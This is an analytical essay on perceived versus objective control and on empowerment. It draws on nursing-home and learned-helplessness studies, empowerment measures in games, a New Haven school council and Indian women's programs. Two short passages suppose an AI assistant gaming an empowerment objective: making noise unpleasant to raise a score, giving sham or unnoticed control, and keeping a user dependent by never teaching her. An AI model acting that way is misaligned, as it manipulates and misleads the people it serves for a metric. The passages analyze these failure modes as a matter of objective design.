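Rodin and Langer returned after 18 months and found that nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents more favorably. By then, seven of 47 people (15%) in the fourth-floor group had died, compared with 13 of 44 (30%) in the other group. Their 1977 article reported a z-score of 3.14 for this difference, which chance would produce less than once in 500 trials. A correction the following year reduced the score to 1.74, which chance would produce about once in 12. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives a similar figure, 1.69. The deaths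 are therefore weak evidence that small choices prolong life, and weaker still because the formula treats residents of the same floor as independent cases.

Banziger and Roush (1983) gave nursing-home residents bird feeders to look after and reported improvements in happiness and activity, which supports the less dramatic finding. But neither experiment can separate the effects of perceived control from those of objective control. The fourth-floor residents really could choose their plants and their film evening, so both kinds of control rose together.

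### Choosing a lottery ticket

In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), Langer looked for cases in which people believe they have influence when they have none. In one experiment, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Some chose their ticket and others were given one. When the seller later asked how much they would sell it for, those who had chosen named an average price of $8.67, and the others $1.96. Langer concluded that choosing had made people feel, at some level, that they could influence a random draw.

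This result has not held up well. Kühberger and colleagues (1995) tried several times to reproduce the effect of choice and failed. Presson and Benassi (1996) combined many experiments on the illusion of control and found an overall effect, but it was larger when researchers asked people how well they could predict an outcome than when they asked how much they could control it. For example, a person may think she has picked a lucky ticket without thinking that she affects the draw.

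People can also underestimate their control. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) found this among participants who had a lot of it. So researchers can't safely infer how much control someone has just from whether that person feels in control.

### Shocks that one animal can stop

To find out what control does by itself, experimenters need to vary it and keep everything else the same. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier did this in 1967, when they were graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania. They gave dogs electric shocks, and some of the dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel. They paired, or "yoked", each of these dogs with another that received identical shocks at the same moments but could not stop them.

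The researchers then put the dogs in a new box, where any of them could escape a shock by jumping over a low hurdle. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, recall that dogs that had control over the earlier shocks learned to escape just as well as dogs that had received none, while the yoked dogs failed to learn. Seligman and Maier called this failure learned helplessness. They thought the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference, and had therefore stopped trying.

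They define an animal as having control over a shock if the probability that the shock ends depends on whether the animal acts. For an animal with one possible action, its capacity over the shock is zero exactly when it has no control in this sense.

However, the size of the difference doesn't determine the capacity. In 1979, Alloy and Abramson tested how well people judged their control over a light. Participants chose whether to press a button, and the experiment varied the probability that the light would come on in each case. If the light comes on 75% of the time after a press and 25% of the time without one, the difference is 50 percentage points and the capacity is 0.19 bits. If the figures are 100% and 50%, the difference is the same but the capacity is 0.32 bits, because the light now stays off only when nobody has pressed the button.

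Almost fifty years after the dog experiments, Maier and Seligman (2016), in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, concluded that their original theory "got it backwards". Passivity is the unlearned, default response to prolonged shocks, and animals that can stop the shocks learn that they have control. Shocks activate serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, which leave the animal passive and fearful. When part of the prefrontal cortex detects that the animal has control, it quiets those cells.

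The best evidence comes from experiments in which male rats could stop shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. Researchers changed the activity of the prefrontal cortex during the shocks and later tested whether the rats could learn to escape in a different box:

| Could the rat stop the shocks? | Prefrontal cortex | Later escape |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left alone | Normal |
| Yes | Silenced | Poor |
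| No | Left alone | Poor |
| No | Activated | Normal |

Rats were protected from the later effects of the shocks if their brains registered control, whether or not they had it. Rats with a silenced cortex learned to turn the wheel as quickly as other rats, and turning it stopped the shocks just as reliably, but they behaved afterwards as if they had never had control. Rats with an activated cortex had no control but were protected as if they did.

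Experiments with female rats support the same conclusion. Control did not protect them, although they turned the wheel as well as males did. The females seem to have relied on a brain system for habits, which does not detect whether an action causes a result. When researchers silenced that system, control protected them too.

An animal's past control also matters. Rats that had been able to stop shocks as adolescents coped better with inescapable shocks 56 days later. They had no more control over the later shocks than other rats, so a measure of their current options would give both groups the same score.

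Even male rats that could stop the shocks showed the same rise in stress hormones and the same loss of interest in sugar as their yoked partners. Rats also cannot report what they believe, so activity in their prefrontal cortex is at best a rough counterpart of perceived control in people.

Human experiments give some support. Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, exposed people to an unpleasant tone that some could stop and others couldn't, then gave everyone 18 chances to escape or avoid it by another method. People who had been unable to stop the tone did worse, as the dogs had. Hiroto also told some participants that success depended on skill and others that it depended on chance. Those told it was chance did worse, although the apparatus was the same.

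In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, participants grew passive after repeated tones that they couldn't control, but began to avoid the tones again in a new setting that gave them control. *Sense of control buffers against stress* varied people's sense of control by asking them to stop a spinning wheel and changing its size and speed to make this easier or harder. People who had felt more in control reported less stress afterwards, though one reviewer pointed out that the researchers had tested this only on the same day. In both experiments, the people who felt more in control also had more control, so neither separates perceived from objective control as cleanly as an experiment in which people have a switch but never press it.

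### Three listeners

Suppose three people sit through the same noise, and none of them ever tries to stop it. One has a working button. Another has a dead button that she believes would work, and the third has no button at all. Counting only whether the noise continues, their scores are:

| Listener | Capacity | Effective empowerment | Does she believe she could stop the noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
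| Working button | 1 bit | 0 bits | Yes |
| Dead button | 0 bits | 0 bits | Yes |
| No button | 0 bits | 0 bits | No |

Glass and Singer's results suggest that the listeners with buttons would do about equally well afterwards, and better than the one without. Neither measure ranks them this way. Capacity is the same for the woman with the dead button and the woman with none. Effective empowerment is 0 for all of them, because none of them presses. An assistant that maximized it could even raise the score of the woman with the working button to 1 bit by making the noise so unpleasant that she pressed half the time.

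One could instead calculate capacity from what each woman expects her actions to do. The scores would then be 1, 1 and 0 bits, matching the women's beliefs. But under this rule, anyone could raise a woman's score by lying to her about a button.

If the aim is only for people to feel and cope better, there is a good case for counting the belief that one has control. The woman whose button doesn't work seems to benefit as much as she would from a working one, and nobody is worse off as long as she never presses it. A measure that scores her the same as a woman with no button misses something that matters to her.

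A participant who wrongly believes that a button will stop the noise will discover her mistake if the noise becomes painful and she presses it. By then she may have passed up a chance to leave the room. A false belief in control is even less useful against another person. A nursing-home resident may take comfort in thinking that she can refuse a sedative, but her belief won't stop staff who would give it to her anyway. It may even help them, since a resident who thinks she has a veto has no reason to ask for one. A borrower who wrongly believes that she could overrule her husband is in much the same position.

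Objective control therefore seems more important than perceived control wherever someone else has an interest in the outcome. People can still lose it later, as the residents did in Richard Schulz's study of nursing-home visitors, but while they have it, it works if someone tests it.

### Do people respond to the formal quantity?

If feeling in control can differ from having control, people may not respond to information-theoretic empowerment at all. Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013), in *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control*, tested whether they do with a driving game on a phone. Twelve people played three versions for two minutes each, steering left, right or not at all to keep a car on a randomly moving road. With three reliable actions, the driver had log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of empowerment. Random disturbances to the car's position reduced this to 0.49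 bits, and adding a delay reduced it to 0.06.

At each lower level of empowerment, the drivers on average spent more time off the road, rated their performance lower and felt more frustrated. Nine of the twelve preferred the version with the highest empowerment. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) cites this result and Seligman's work to support the idea that people suffer when their actions seem to have random effects or none.

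The experiment doesn't show that empowerment itself caused the frustration, because disturbances and delays also make steering harder, and people dislike failing. A better test would compare two versions in which players do equally well but have different capacities. The empowerment score also matched drivers' experience only loosely. Drivers performed about as well with 0.06 bits as with 0.49, and four of them liked the 0.49-bit version least, perhaps because the car jumped about erratically. When they lost control, some drivers put in more effort and others less.

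*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger study of what people choose to explore. It analyzed more than four million moves by 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with earth, air, fire and water and combine elements to make up to 720 new ones. The game offers no external reward, but 563 people each made more than a thousand attempts.

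In the study, an element's empowerment is the number of different elements it can help to produce. Combining clay with life produces a human, which leads to 83 more elements, while combining space with life produces an alien, which leads to one. This measure is a count of later possibilities rather than a channel capacity, though the idea is similar.

Players tended to choose combinations likely to produce empowering elements, and to use those elements as soon as they made them. They were also more likely to keep playing after making one. Part of this could reflect a preference for combinations that seemed likely to work. When Brändle and colleagues controlled for this by comparing successful choices with other successful combinations, and failed choices with other failed ones, empowerment still predicted what players chose, but only weakly.

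In the next experiment, 195 people played simplified versions of an earlier edition of the game. About half saw ordinary names and pictures, while the others saw scrambled pictures with labels such as "Vode" and "Phrime". The rules for combining elements were the same in both versions. Players who could recognize the elements again favored empowering ones and discovered 89 on average. Those with the scrambled version showed no such preference and discovered 28.

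This is the study's most informative result for anyone who wants to use empowerment as an objective. Both groups had the same possibilities, so empowerment calculated from the rules would be the same for both. But people pursued those possibilities only when they could guess where an element might lead. They seem to respond to the options they recognize, which may be far fewer than the ones they have. The researchers paid these players for each new element, while the online players had played for fun, which weakens the comparison.

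Later work mostly links empowerment to how people play. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compared people, including children, with AI agents in the same game. People with higher empowerment tended to perform better. The variety of situations they encountered rose quickly and then leveled off, while their empowerment went on rising, so seeking novelty may be more useful early in exploration and seeking control more useful later. But good players also acquire more ways to act, so the correlation doesn't show that they were aiming for empowerment. The paper also cites Melnikoff and colleagues (2022), who linked empowerment to "flow", the experience of being absorbed in an activity. In an exploratory study, Guckelsberger (2017) found that empowerment could be used to generate game levels that players experienced in noticeably different ways.

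### Two ways for an assistant to go wrong

An AI assistant that maximized a person's capacity could give her control that she never notices. For example, it could install a working button under the listener's chair without telling her. Her score would rise by a full bit, but she would be as helpless against the noise as before, and the button would be useless to her even in an emergency because she would not know it was there.

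Rewarding the assistant for how much control people say they have would fix this, but it would encourage the opposite error of making people feel in control without giving them control. A button that does nothing may be easier to provide than one that works, and a listener who never presses the button will rate the assistant just as highly.

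## A school's governing council: whether an outsider can empower someone

In January 1971, the teachers who ran a public high school in New Haven, Connecticut, set up a governing council and gave two-thirds of its votes to parents and students. They wanted to share actual control of the school. Over the next few years, parents, students and teachers increasingly agreed that the teachers still governed the school. Gruber and Trickett followed the council and concluded in *Can We Empower Others?* (1987) that attempts by one group to empower another tend to undermine themselves.

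Gruber, a political scientist, took verbatim notes of the council's meetings until 1974. She and Trickett also used yearly interviews with the council's members and with every teacher at the school. They measured empowerment by how much decision-making power people exercised, regardless of how they felt about it.

### Fifteen equal votes

High School in the Community opened in 1970 with 165 students and no principal. Its teachers made decisions together and tried to reach consensus, but some of them felt uneasy that parents and students had no vote. They also had practical reasons to involve parents, since the school needed allies against attacks from outside and parent participation helped it meet the conditions for federal money.

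The council had five parents, five students and five teachers. At a full meeting, the teachers needed at least three votes from the other two groups to win. The first members wrote bylaws that gave the council authority over the general budget, hiring and firing, discipline, attendance, the curriculum, admissions and anything else it chose to take up.

At first the council used this authority. It decided not to admit ninth graders, although most of the teachers disagreed. One year it insisted on interviewing applicants for teaching jobs and rejected every candidate for one position.

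But teachers raised well over two-thirds of the issues the council discussed, and many members thought most of these issues were trivial. When a teacher asked what the council wanted in a new English teacher, the parents mostly asked the teachers for their opinion. Only one student answered, after prompting from a teacher. In early 1973 the faculty reorganized the school's administration without telling the council. Over a third of the council's meetings in the last two years of the study failed to reach a quorum, and in the second of those years the council did not meet until February.

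Suppose the school could adopt any of four attendance policies. If the council chooses one, its members together have 2 bits of control over the policy. If the teachers choose one and the council can only approve it or send the school back to its old policy, the council has 1 bit. If the teachers will keep their policy whatever the council says, the council has 0 bits. The council's powers under the bylaws would be the same in all three cases. In spring 1971 the faculty asked the council to approve an attendance policy that was already in effect, which may have been close to the third case.

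### Why the teachers kept control

Gruber and Trickett think the teachers kept power because the groups had unequal resources, not because the teachers set out to keep it. Teachers were at the school all day and heard about the wider school system, while parents learned about the school mainly from their children. One parent said that if the staff did not raise problems, "we don't know they exist." Parents also deferred to the teachers' training, and the teachers had to carry out most of the decisions. When a parent suggested moving from quarters to trimesters, a teacher said it was "dangerous" for the council to consider this before the faculty had, and the council took no action.

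The same group had nearly all these advantages, and those advantages grew with time. When the school was new, nobody knew much about running it. As the teachers learned, they found it harder to imagine anyone else making the decisions. By 1974 some of them said they didn't trust parents or wouldn't want them to run the school. One of these teachers had complained less than two years earlier that authority had not yet spread to the council.

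The council's organization made things worse. Some members distrusted permanent leaders, and the chair changed so often that complaints got lost and promised reports never arrived. The council had no staff or budget. Teachers could consult one another every day, but parents had no easy way to find out what other parents wanted. Rappaport warned in 1981 that rights without resources or services are a cruel joke. He was writing about people who depend on social services, but parents who could vote on a budget but didn't know enough to draft one had a milder version of the same problem.

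One exception supports this explanation. The school lost several days to a teachers' strike in 1973, and the faculty proposed a new schedule. The student members knew, as the teachers did not, how other students would probably react, and the council revised the proposal substantially.

Unequal resources may not explain everything, though. Some parents said they wanted to feel comfortable with the school but did not need to control it. A parent who could take part but prefers to leave the school to its teachers hasn't obviously lost anything. Others admitted they hesitated to raise problems for fear of antagonizing their child's teachers. Their silence is much more worrying, but both kinds of parent would look the same in a count of who spoke at meetings.

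### The paradox as an argument

Gruber and Trickett had expected better conditions to produce better results. The school was small, new and committed to equality, and the powerful group had started the experiment itself. They therefore saw its failure as a sign of a general problem, which they called the paradox of empowerment. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A group can give others power only if it already has more power than they do.
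2. It has more power because of its position, which brings knowledge, responsibility and control over what happens to decisions.
3. Giving others power does not change that position.
4. A group that keeps its position can ignore, override or take back what it gave.
5. People have only partial power if another group can ignore, override or take back what they have.
6. People with partial power achieve little, which discourages the other group from giving them more.

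A group therefore can't fully empower others unless it gives up the advantages that let it empower them. The same argument applies to international donors who speak of empowering women.

Premise 1 is plausible for votes and budgets but not for information. The neighbor who told a resident about other ways to influence the town council did not need any influence of her own. In a 1994 chapter that Esplen and colleagues summarize, Batliwala holds that empowerment starts from within, but that external agents provide access to new ideas and information. Rappaport defines empowerment as a process by which people gain mastery over their affairs. On both views, an outsider can contribute to the process but can't complete it for anyone.

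Premise 2 fits the school well, because its teachers owed most of their power to their jobs. It fits less well where power comes from a law that other people can change. If a husband controls the family's land only because the law bars his wife from owning any, parliament could end that advantage by repealing the law, whether or not he wanted to empower her.

Premise 3, that giving away power leaves the giver's position unchanged, is probably the weakest. When men in Bangladesh transferred land to their wives to qualify for housing loans, they lost part of what had made them powerful. The New Haven teachers could have done something similar. Gruber and Trickett suggest that the school might have required the council's consent for certain decisions. The teachers would then have bound themselves in advance, and even a busy or reluctant teacher could not have bypassed the council on those decisions.

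Whether a group can take back what it gave, as premise 4 claims, depends on what it gave. Nobody can confiscate a skill, although circumstances may make it useless. A man who has legally transferred land to his wife may need her signature or a court order to get it back. The right to vote is also hard to withdraw, because people can use their votes to resist. In 1993 India amended its constitution to reserve a third of village council seats for women. Parliament could reverse this, but only openly and probably against strong opposition. A secure right can still be hard to use. Esplen and colleagues describe research in six Indian states in which some women used their seats to raise their own concerns, while others struggled with authority they had not sought.

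Rowlands makes much the same point as premise 5 when she warns that power that can be bestowed can as easily be withdrawn. This is a good warning but too strict a definition. Almost everyone's power depends on other people, since even a vote is worthless if officials refuse to count it. It matters more how easily others could interfere and whether they have a reason to. Interfering with the council would be easy, because the teachers could sideline it just by not mentioning something.

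New Haven fits the downward spiral that premise 6 predicts. But Gruber and Trickett also think that more issues like the strike schedule, on which parents or students knew something useful, might have made members less apathetic and the faculty less wary. People can also do more with limited help than the helper intended. Esplen and colleagues summarize research on development organizations in Ghana, India and Mexico in which groups were set up purely to raise women's incomes, but the women used them as a place away from men where they could set their own priorities.

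The argument is therefore strong against gifts like the council's votes, which the giver could ignore with almost no consequences, but it doesn't prove that nobody can empower anyone else.

### What outsiders can do

Perkins and Zimmerman describe a model by Fawcett and colleagues that lists 33 activities for supporting a community's empowerment. The activities fall under four strategies: building people's experience and skills, strengthening their groups, removing barriers, and adding support and resources. Most of these strategies largely avoid the paradox. If a lawyer gets a court to strike down a rule that kept women out of a market, the women can trade there without depending on the lawyer's goodwill. Extra resources are less secure, because a funder can stop paying.

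An outsider who removes a barrier also has to accept what people do next. Rowlands argues that a development worker can't expect to control the outcome of genuine empowerment. The New Haven teachers, who saw themselves as guardians of the school's philosophy, found this difficult. They resisted giving the council power over particular courses because they feared it might reject innovative ones. Their fear was reasonable, but it left the council with the least authority over the matters the teachers cared about most.

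Gruber and Trickett recommend strong leadership at the start, to counteract the inequalities that members bring with them. They admit this is risky, since leaders may refuse to step down and members may get used to following them. Strong leadership still seems better than an informal hierarchy that nobody chose and that is hard to challenge.

Barbara Cruikshank, an American political theorist, argues in *The Will to Empower* (1999) that programs to empower people are also a way of exercising power over them, because they try to produce a particular kind of citizen who is active and able to govern herself. In one of her examples, the American antipoverty program of the 1960s, organizers had to define "the poor" as a group with shared interests before they could mobilize them. Even if a woman keeps a skill after her teacher leaves, someone else may have decided what a capable woman should be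 like and that she needed the skill.

Cruikshank does not conclude that such programs are always harmful. *Struggling over empowerment* similarly warns feminist and other critical educators against claims about "what we can do for you" but does not ask them to stop teaching. Both are right that help can influence people even when the helper takes nothing in return. But friends and parents influence people too, so influence alone can't be the objection. It matters more whether the woman could have refused the lesson or asked for another one.

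### Visitors who stopped coming

The New Haven council lost its power gradually. Richard Schulz, an American psychologist, studied people who gained a little control and then lost it on a fixed date. Dickens, Richards and colleagues (2011), in *Interventions targeting social isolation in older people*, include his 1976 experiment in their review. Students visited residents of a private, church-affiliated retirement home for two months. The 40 residents, whose average age was 81.5, were in four groups of ten:

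| Group | Visits |
|---|---|
| Control | The resident decided how often the student came and for how long |
| Prediction | The resident knew when the student would come but could not decide it |
| Random | The student came without notice |
| No visits | None |

Residents who could control or predict their visits became more socially active, spent more time in active pursuits and planned more activities. These effects were statistically significant only when Schulz pooled the two groups and compared them with the other two combined, so the experiment is not good evidence that control helped residents more than predictability did. This matters for the formal measure, because a resident who knows that a visitor will come at three o'clock but can't change that has 0 bits of control over the visit. Dickens and colleagues also rate the study at high risk of bias, because it was unclear how Schulz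 assigned residents to groups or dealt with missing data.

Schulz and Hanusa (1978) followed the residents for up to 42 months after the visits ended. The two groups that had benefited declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the other two stayed about the same. With at most ten people in each group, one or two illnesses could have changed the averages a lot. The result is still troubling, because the visits that helped at first may have left people worse off than no visits.

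Losing a friend could explain part of the decline. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives on the Impact of Allied Health Student Placements on Service Delivery* describes how residents of Australian care homes grew attached to students on placement and missed them when they left. But Schulz's random group also lost its visitors and did not decline. Its members could never count on a visit, so they may have lost less when the visits stopped.

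In Langer and Rodin's nursing home, the improvement in nurses' ratings had lasted. Schulz and Hanusa thought the difference might come from what residents believed about the source of their control. Langer and Rodin's residents had heard that they could manage much of their own lives, which could remain true after the researchers left. Schulz's residents had control only over a student's visits. The explanation is plausible, but the two homes differed in many other ways.

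A count of current options would miss this harm, just as it missed the protection that past control gave the rats.

### An assistant that may not stay

A company that provides an AI assistant can withdraw it, raise its price or go bankrupt. Suppose a woman can reach only two outcomes by herself, but eight if an assistant does the work for her. Her information-theoretic empowerment is 3 bits with the assistant and 1 bit without it. If the assistant taught her instead, she could then reach four outcomes even if the company withdrew it.

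Let q be the probability that someone withdraws the assistant. If it does the work for her, her average score is 3 × (1 − q) + 1 × q, or 3 − 2q:

| Plan | Assistant stays | Assistant leaves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the work for her | 3 bits | 1 bit | 3 − 2q bits |
| Teach her | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Teaching has the higher average only if q is more than one half. If the objective is calculated as though the assistant will always stay, q is zero, and teaching scores 2 bits while not teaching scores 3. An assistant that maximizes this objective therefore never teaches her in this example, however likely withdrawal is. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, who work on objectives for AI systems, have proposed a remedy for this kind of dependence.

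The threshold changes if relying on the assistant makes her forget what she knew. If she could then reach only one outcome on her own, doing the work for her would be worth 3 − 3q bits, and teaching would be better whenever q exceeded one third.

Which option is better also depends on how many years are counted. Suppose there is a 10% chance at the start of each year that the assistant disappears for good. Over ten years, doing the work gives her an average of 2.17 bits a year, which is more than teaching would. Over twenty years, the average falls to 1.79 bits a year, and teaching is better. A designer who chooses the shorter period has therefore decided against teaching, perhaps without noticing.

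An assistant might have no reason to teach her even if it could do so without giving up any of its other help. With both teaching and help, she would have 3 bits while the assistant stayed and 2 if it left, which is better than help alone for any q above zero. But if the objective is calculated as if the assistant will stay, the two plans score the same. Any small drawback of teaching, such as taking an hour of her time, would then make help alone score higher.

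These calculations treat withdrawal as an accident. A provider could instead refuse help only when the woman wants something it dislikes. Suppose it blocks four of the eight outcomes and she can't reach those four alone. She then has four outcomes left, or 2 bits, the same as if the assistant had taught her. But the provider chooses which four she keeps, and it can change that choice later.

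## Women's groups in India: the charge that empowerment was depoliticized

In 1987 the Indian government began a program for some of the country's poorest women. It avoided several of the New Haven council's problems. Fieldworkers spent months forming groups before the groups tried to decide much, and the women chose what to work on. The program reached about 42,000 villages, but the government stopped funding it in 2016. By then many more women belonged to savings groups, which officials also credited with empowering them. Critics say that officials and aid donors depoliticized empowerment by treating unequal power as a matter of loans and training.

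### Mahila Samakhya

Indian feminists had won new laws against rape in custody and violence over dowries. But the women who led these campaigns came mostly from upper castes, and critics doubted that they spoke for the poorest women, who were often Dalits, whose castes others treated as untouchable, or Adivasis, members of indigenous tribes. In 1984 the state of Rajasthan and two outside agencies began organizing such women to question discrimination in their own villages. The national government adopted the method three years later in a program called Mahila Samakhya, roughly "women speaking with equal voice".

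*The political economy of women's empowerment policies in India* (Jha, Menon and Ghatak, 2022) describes a program with no targets and no end date. A fieldworker, usually from a marginalized community herself, spent six months to a year gaining the trust of a group of women. The group sat in a circle so that nobody looked like the leader, and never met in a prominent villager's house. The fieldworker did not handle the group's money and had to accept its decisions even when she disagreed.

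Much of the work was conversation. One fieldworker would ask Dalit women why they could not eat with upper-caste families. If they answered that others considered them unclean, she asked how their touch could pollute cooked rice when it had not polluted the grain they harvested. In another case, fieldworkers arranged a moonlit dinner so that women who rarely left home after dark would go out together once.

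Sister Sujitha, who became the program's first director in Bihar, had learned earlier why the groups needed to be separate. She once let a poor widow from the highest caste join a meeting of Musahars, one of the most deprived Dalit communities. The widow did the talking, and the Musahar women, who were usually outspoken, fell silent. New Haven's parents had similarly deferred to the teachers.

Some groups went on to confront powerful people. A cook who had been dismissed because of her caste learned how to petition the district magistrate and got her job back. When a landlord tried to evict an entire community, the women took him to court, won, and built their own huts on the land.

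These stories come from people who had been part of the program and probably remembered its successes best. *Empowering Women through Education and Influence* tests the program more systematically, using statistical methods meant to separate its effect from differences between women who joined and women who didn't. Taking part significantly increased women's freedom of movement, political participation and access to jobs. Women who lived near participants but had not joined also gained, compared with women in places without the program. These methods can't fully rule out that bolder women were more likely to join. But Mahila Samakhya deliberately began in poor districts where few women could read, so its villages probably didn't start with an advantage.

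The program had weaknesses of its own. As it grew, it valued literacy more than experience in hiring, which kept many of the women it served out of its better jobs. Some groups depended on one forceful member, and some fieldworkers began to act like officials dealing with beneficiaries. Lack of money made these problems worse. During the three years in which Jha and colleagues observed the program in Karnataka, it went 18 months without funds. Some staff paid for activities from their savings, and others could no longer afford rent.

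The government gave no official reason for ending the program. Jha and colleagues suspect that the ruling party, which had come to power in 2014, disliked its feminism, but they acknowledge that no public record of the discussions exists. They also blame a change in what policymakers counted as evidence, from slow processes to quick outcomes. Some of the women's empowerment was conferred, and they lost that part when the money stopped, but the cook still knew how to petition a magistrate.

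### Savings groups and the national mission

A self-help group usually consists of 10 to 20 women from one village who save together and lend to one another. Charities, banks and state governments set up such groups from the 1980s onward, and in 2011 the central government made them the basis of a National Rural Livelihoods Mission. By 2025, about 100 million households belonged to some nine million groups, according to official figures. The mission links groups into village organizations, and these into larger federations, according to Scroll.in's *Women's self-help groups in rural India have pushed past obstacles*.

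Mahila Samakhya had to compete with these groups. Jha and colleagues counted at least 50 of them in one village in Karnataka. Some women there had borrowed from several and couldn't get any more credit. Most of the women Mahila Samakhya approached didn't want another round of meetings.

Systematic reviewers have found that the savings groups increase women's economic and political power, though they found no clear gain in psychological empowerment. They found no evidence that joining makes domestic violence more likely, but they did find that the poorest women often can't take part. Results on household decisions are mixed, perhaps because a typical loan is too small to matter unless the lending continues for years. In a large evaluation that Scroll.in reports, groups in federations benefited more, partly because they had better access to banks, and household income rose more in groups with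 a village organization.

These gains are hard to measure. *The power of the collective empowers women* followed 1,470 rural women in five states and scored them on two versions of the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index. The index counts group membership as an indicator, so a woman can raise her score just by joining the program being evaluated.

### Batliwala's account

Batliwala (2007), in *Taking the Power out of Empowerment*, made the best-known case that empowerment had been depoliticized. She had helped the education department design its approach to women's equality in 1986. In 1993, after consulting more than 25 organizations across South Asia, she defined empowerment as a process that transforms relations of power. This process challenges the beliefs that justify inequality, changes who controls resources, and transforms institutions such as the family and the state. She warned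 even then that credit or land titles alone would not be enough.

In her account, the early groups' success attracted politicians who wanted a safer version. India had turned to free-market policies by the mid-1990s, but the rural poor were its largest group of voters and regularly voted out governments that failed them. Parties needed to raise poor people's incomes without upsetting those who held power over the poor, so they reduced women's empowerment to two manageable policies, savings groups and reserved seats on village councils. Donors went along because loans produced results they could count. By the time she wrote, an IT company in Bangalore was advertising jobs with the slogan "Empower yourself".

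Batliwala calls this an account of her own experience and admits that she had championed the older approach, so it is not a neutral history. She also overstates the change when she writes that "empowerment" had almost vanished from Indian development, since she reports in the same article that virtually every government policy claimed to support it. But her complaint about the word's meaning doesn't depend on how often people used it. In a shorter essay from the same year, she wanted feminists to reclaim the word.

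Eyben and Napier-Moore (2008) saw the same change in international agencies. In *Conceptualising Women's Empowerment in International Development Agencies*, they traced how the word's meanings shifted as agencies moved away from the people-centered development of the 1990s.

### Two charges

Batliwala's criticism combines two charges. One is depoliticization, in which the structures that keep people poor or subordinate are ignored. The other is instrumental capture, in which an organization empowers women for the sake of something else, such as growth, loan repayment or healthier children. Either can occur without the other. A health agency might teach women to fight caste discrimination at clinics because it wants more children vaccinated, which is instrumental but still political. A charity that values women's confidence for its own sake might depoliticize empowerment by offering only courses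 in positive thinking.

The American anthropologist James Ferguson gave the classic account of depoliticization in *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), a study of a rural project in Lesotho that the World Bank and Canada supported. Men from Lesotho had worked in South African mines for generations, and many rural families lived mainly on their wages. Planners instead described a country of isolated farmers who needed better techniques and access to markets. A project could supply techniques and roads but could do little about the terms on which South Africa used Lesotho's labor, so the planners left those terms out. The project mostly failed to change farming, but it extended the government's reach into the mountains. Ferguson did not think anyone had planned this outcome, whereas in Batliwala's explanation politicians knew what they were avoiding.

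Cornwall and Brock (2005), in *Beyond Buzzwords*, suggest how language itself could help depoliticize empowerment. They borrow the idea of a "chain of equivalence" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. When writers repeatedly use several words together, each word keeps mainly the meanings that fit the others. "Empowerment" suggests people making demands on the powerful when it appears with "collective struggle", but something nobody could object to when it appears with "good governance" and "partnership". Organizations as different as the World Bank, ActionAid and War on Want could all adopt the mission of a world free of poverty, because the phrase doesn't commit them to any particular way of achieving it.

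Cornwall and Brock caution that they are studying words, and that staff in the same organization may disagree about what its words mean. They also agree with the French philosopher Michel Foucault that opposing sides can use the same language for different purposes. For example, a village woman could quote a ministry's promise of empowerment to an official who refuses to see her.

The World Bank's definition of empowerment is a good test of both charges. *Empowerment and Poverty Reduction* (Narayan 2002), a sourcebook prepared for the Bank, defines empowerment as expanding poor people's assets and their capabilities to take part in, negotiate with, influence, control and hold accountable the institutions that affect their lives. It says that powerlessness is part of how institutions treat poor people, and it lists information, participation, accountability and the capacity to organize locally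 as four things that support empowerment. This definition is clearly about power, and it is more political than bookkeeping training.

The charge of instrumental capture fits much better. The sourcebook's opening chapter links empowerment to "development effectiveness", under headings about good governance and growth. A later World Bank training module offers a framework to "help change power relations and, in turn, reduce poverty". Such language spread quickly, and in 2005 Ruth Alsop of the World Bank counted 32 national poverty strategies that named empowerment as a goal or a means.

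But instrumental motives predate the savings groups. Batliwala says that officials supported the early women's groups partly because they hoped the groups would help them deliver services and outperform other states. Cornwall and Brock quote a 1987 report for the UN children's agency that recommended community participation in economic reform partly because it would win political support and keep costs down. Good and bad programs alike have had mixed motives, so it matters more what a program does when its purpose conflicts with the women's wishes. A lender that measures its success by repayment has a reason to discourage a woman from using her savings to leave her husband, since she might stop repaying.

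### Political effects of savings groups

If savings groups had completely depoliticized empowerment, their members should be no more politically active than other women. Prillaman tested this in *Strength in Numbers* (2017), a study of the central Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, where men were 50 percentage points more likely than women to report having attended a village assembly.

She traces this gap to the household. Local politicians trade benefits, such as subsidy cards, for support, and a family does best by acting together. By custom, a man represents the family. He gains experience and contacts that make him the obvious choice next time, while the wishes women share with one another rarely reach the assembly. According to Crooked Timber's *New Work on Gender and Development*, Prillaman also thinks that women protect themselves by going along with this, since they depend on the household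 for goods and safety. A savings group gives them people outside the household to talk to and act with.

Prillaman tested the theory by comparing villages just inside and just outside the area where an Indian charity called Pradan formed savings groups. Pradan had done this for 15 years, but only in villages within a set distance of its offices, so the two sets of villages should otherwise have been much alike. She surveyed 5,371 women and 2,399 men in 376 villages and carried out more than 200 interviews.

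Women who had taken part were about twice as likely to attend a village assembly or to make a claim on the village leader. Income didn't explain the difference, because it was unrelated to political participation. Prillaman found evidence that members could act together more easily, shared information about politics, and became more confident by speaking in front of one another.

Two neighboring areas show how large the difference could be. In Ghoda Dongri, only 9% of women had ever contacted their local leader. In Kesla, women won 22 of 28 local positions in 2015, although the law reserved only a third for them. They had submitted over 1,900 applications for government services, of which more than 70% had succeeded. These applications are better evidence of power than attending meetings, since New Haven's parents also did that.

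The result is strong evidence against Batliwala's claim that savings groups do "little else but savings and lending". Oxford Policy Management's *Women in India* describes the opportunity for collective action as unanticipated and unintended. Programs that did not address village politics had brought women together regularly without men, and this was apparently enough for some of the women to begin making demands.

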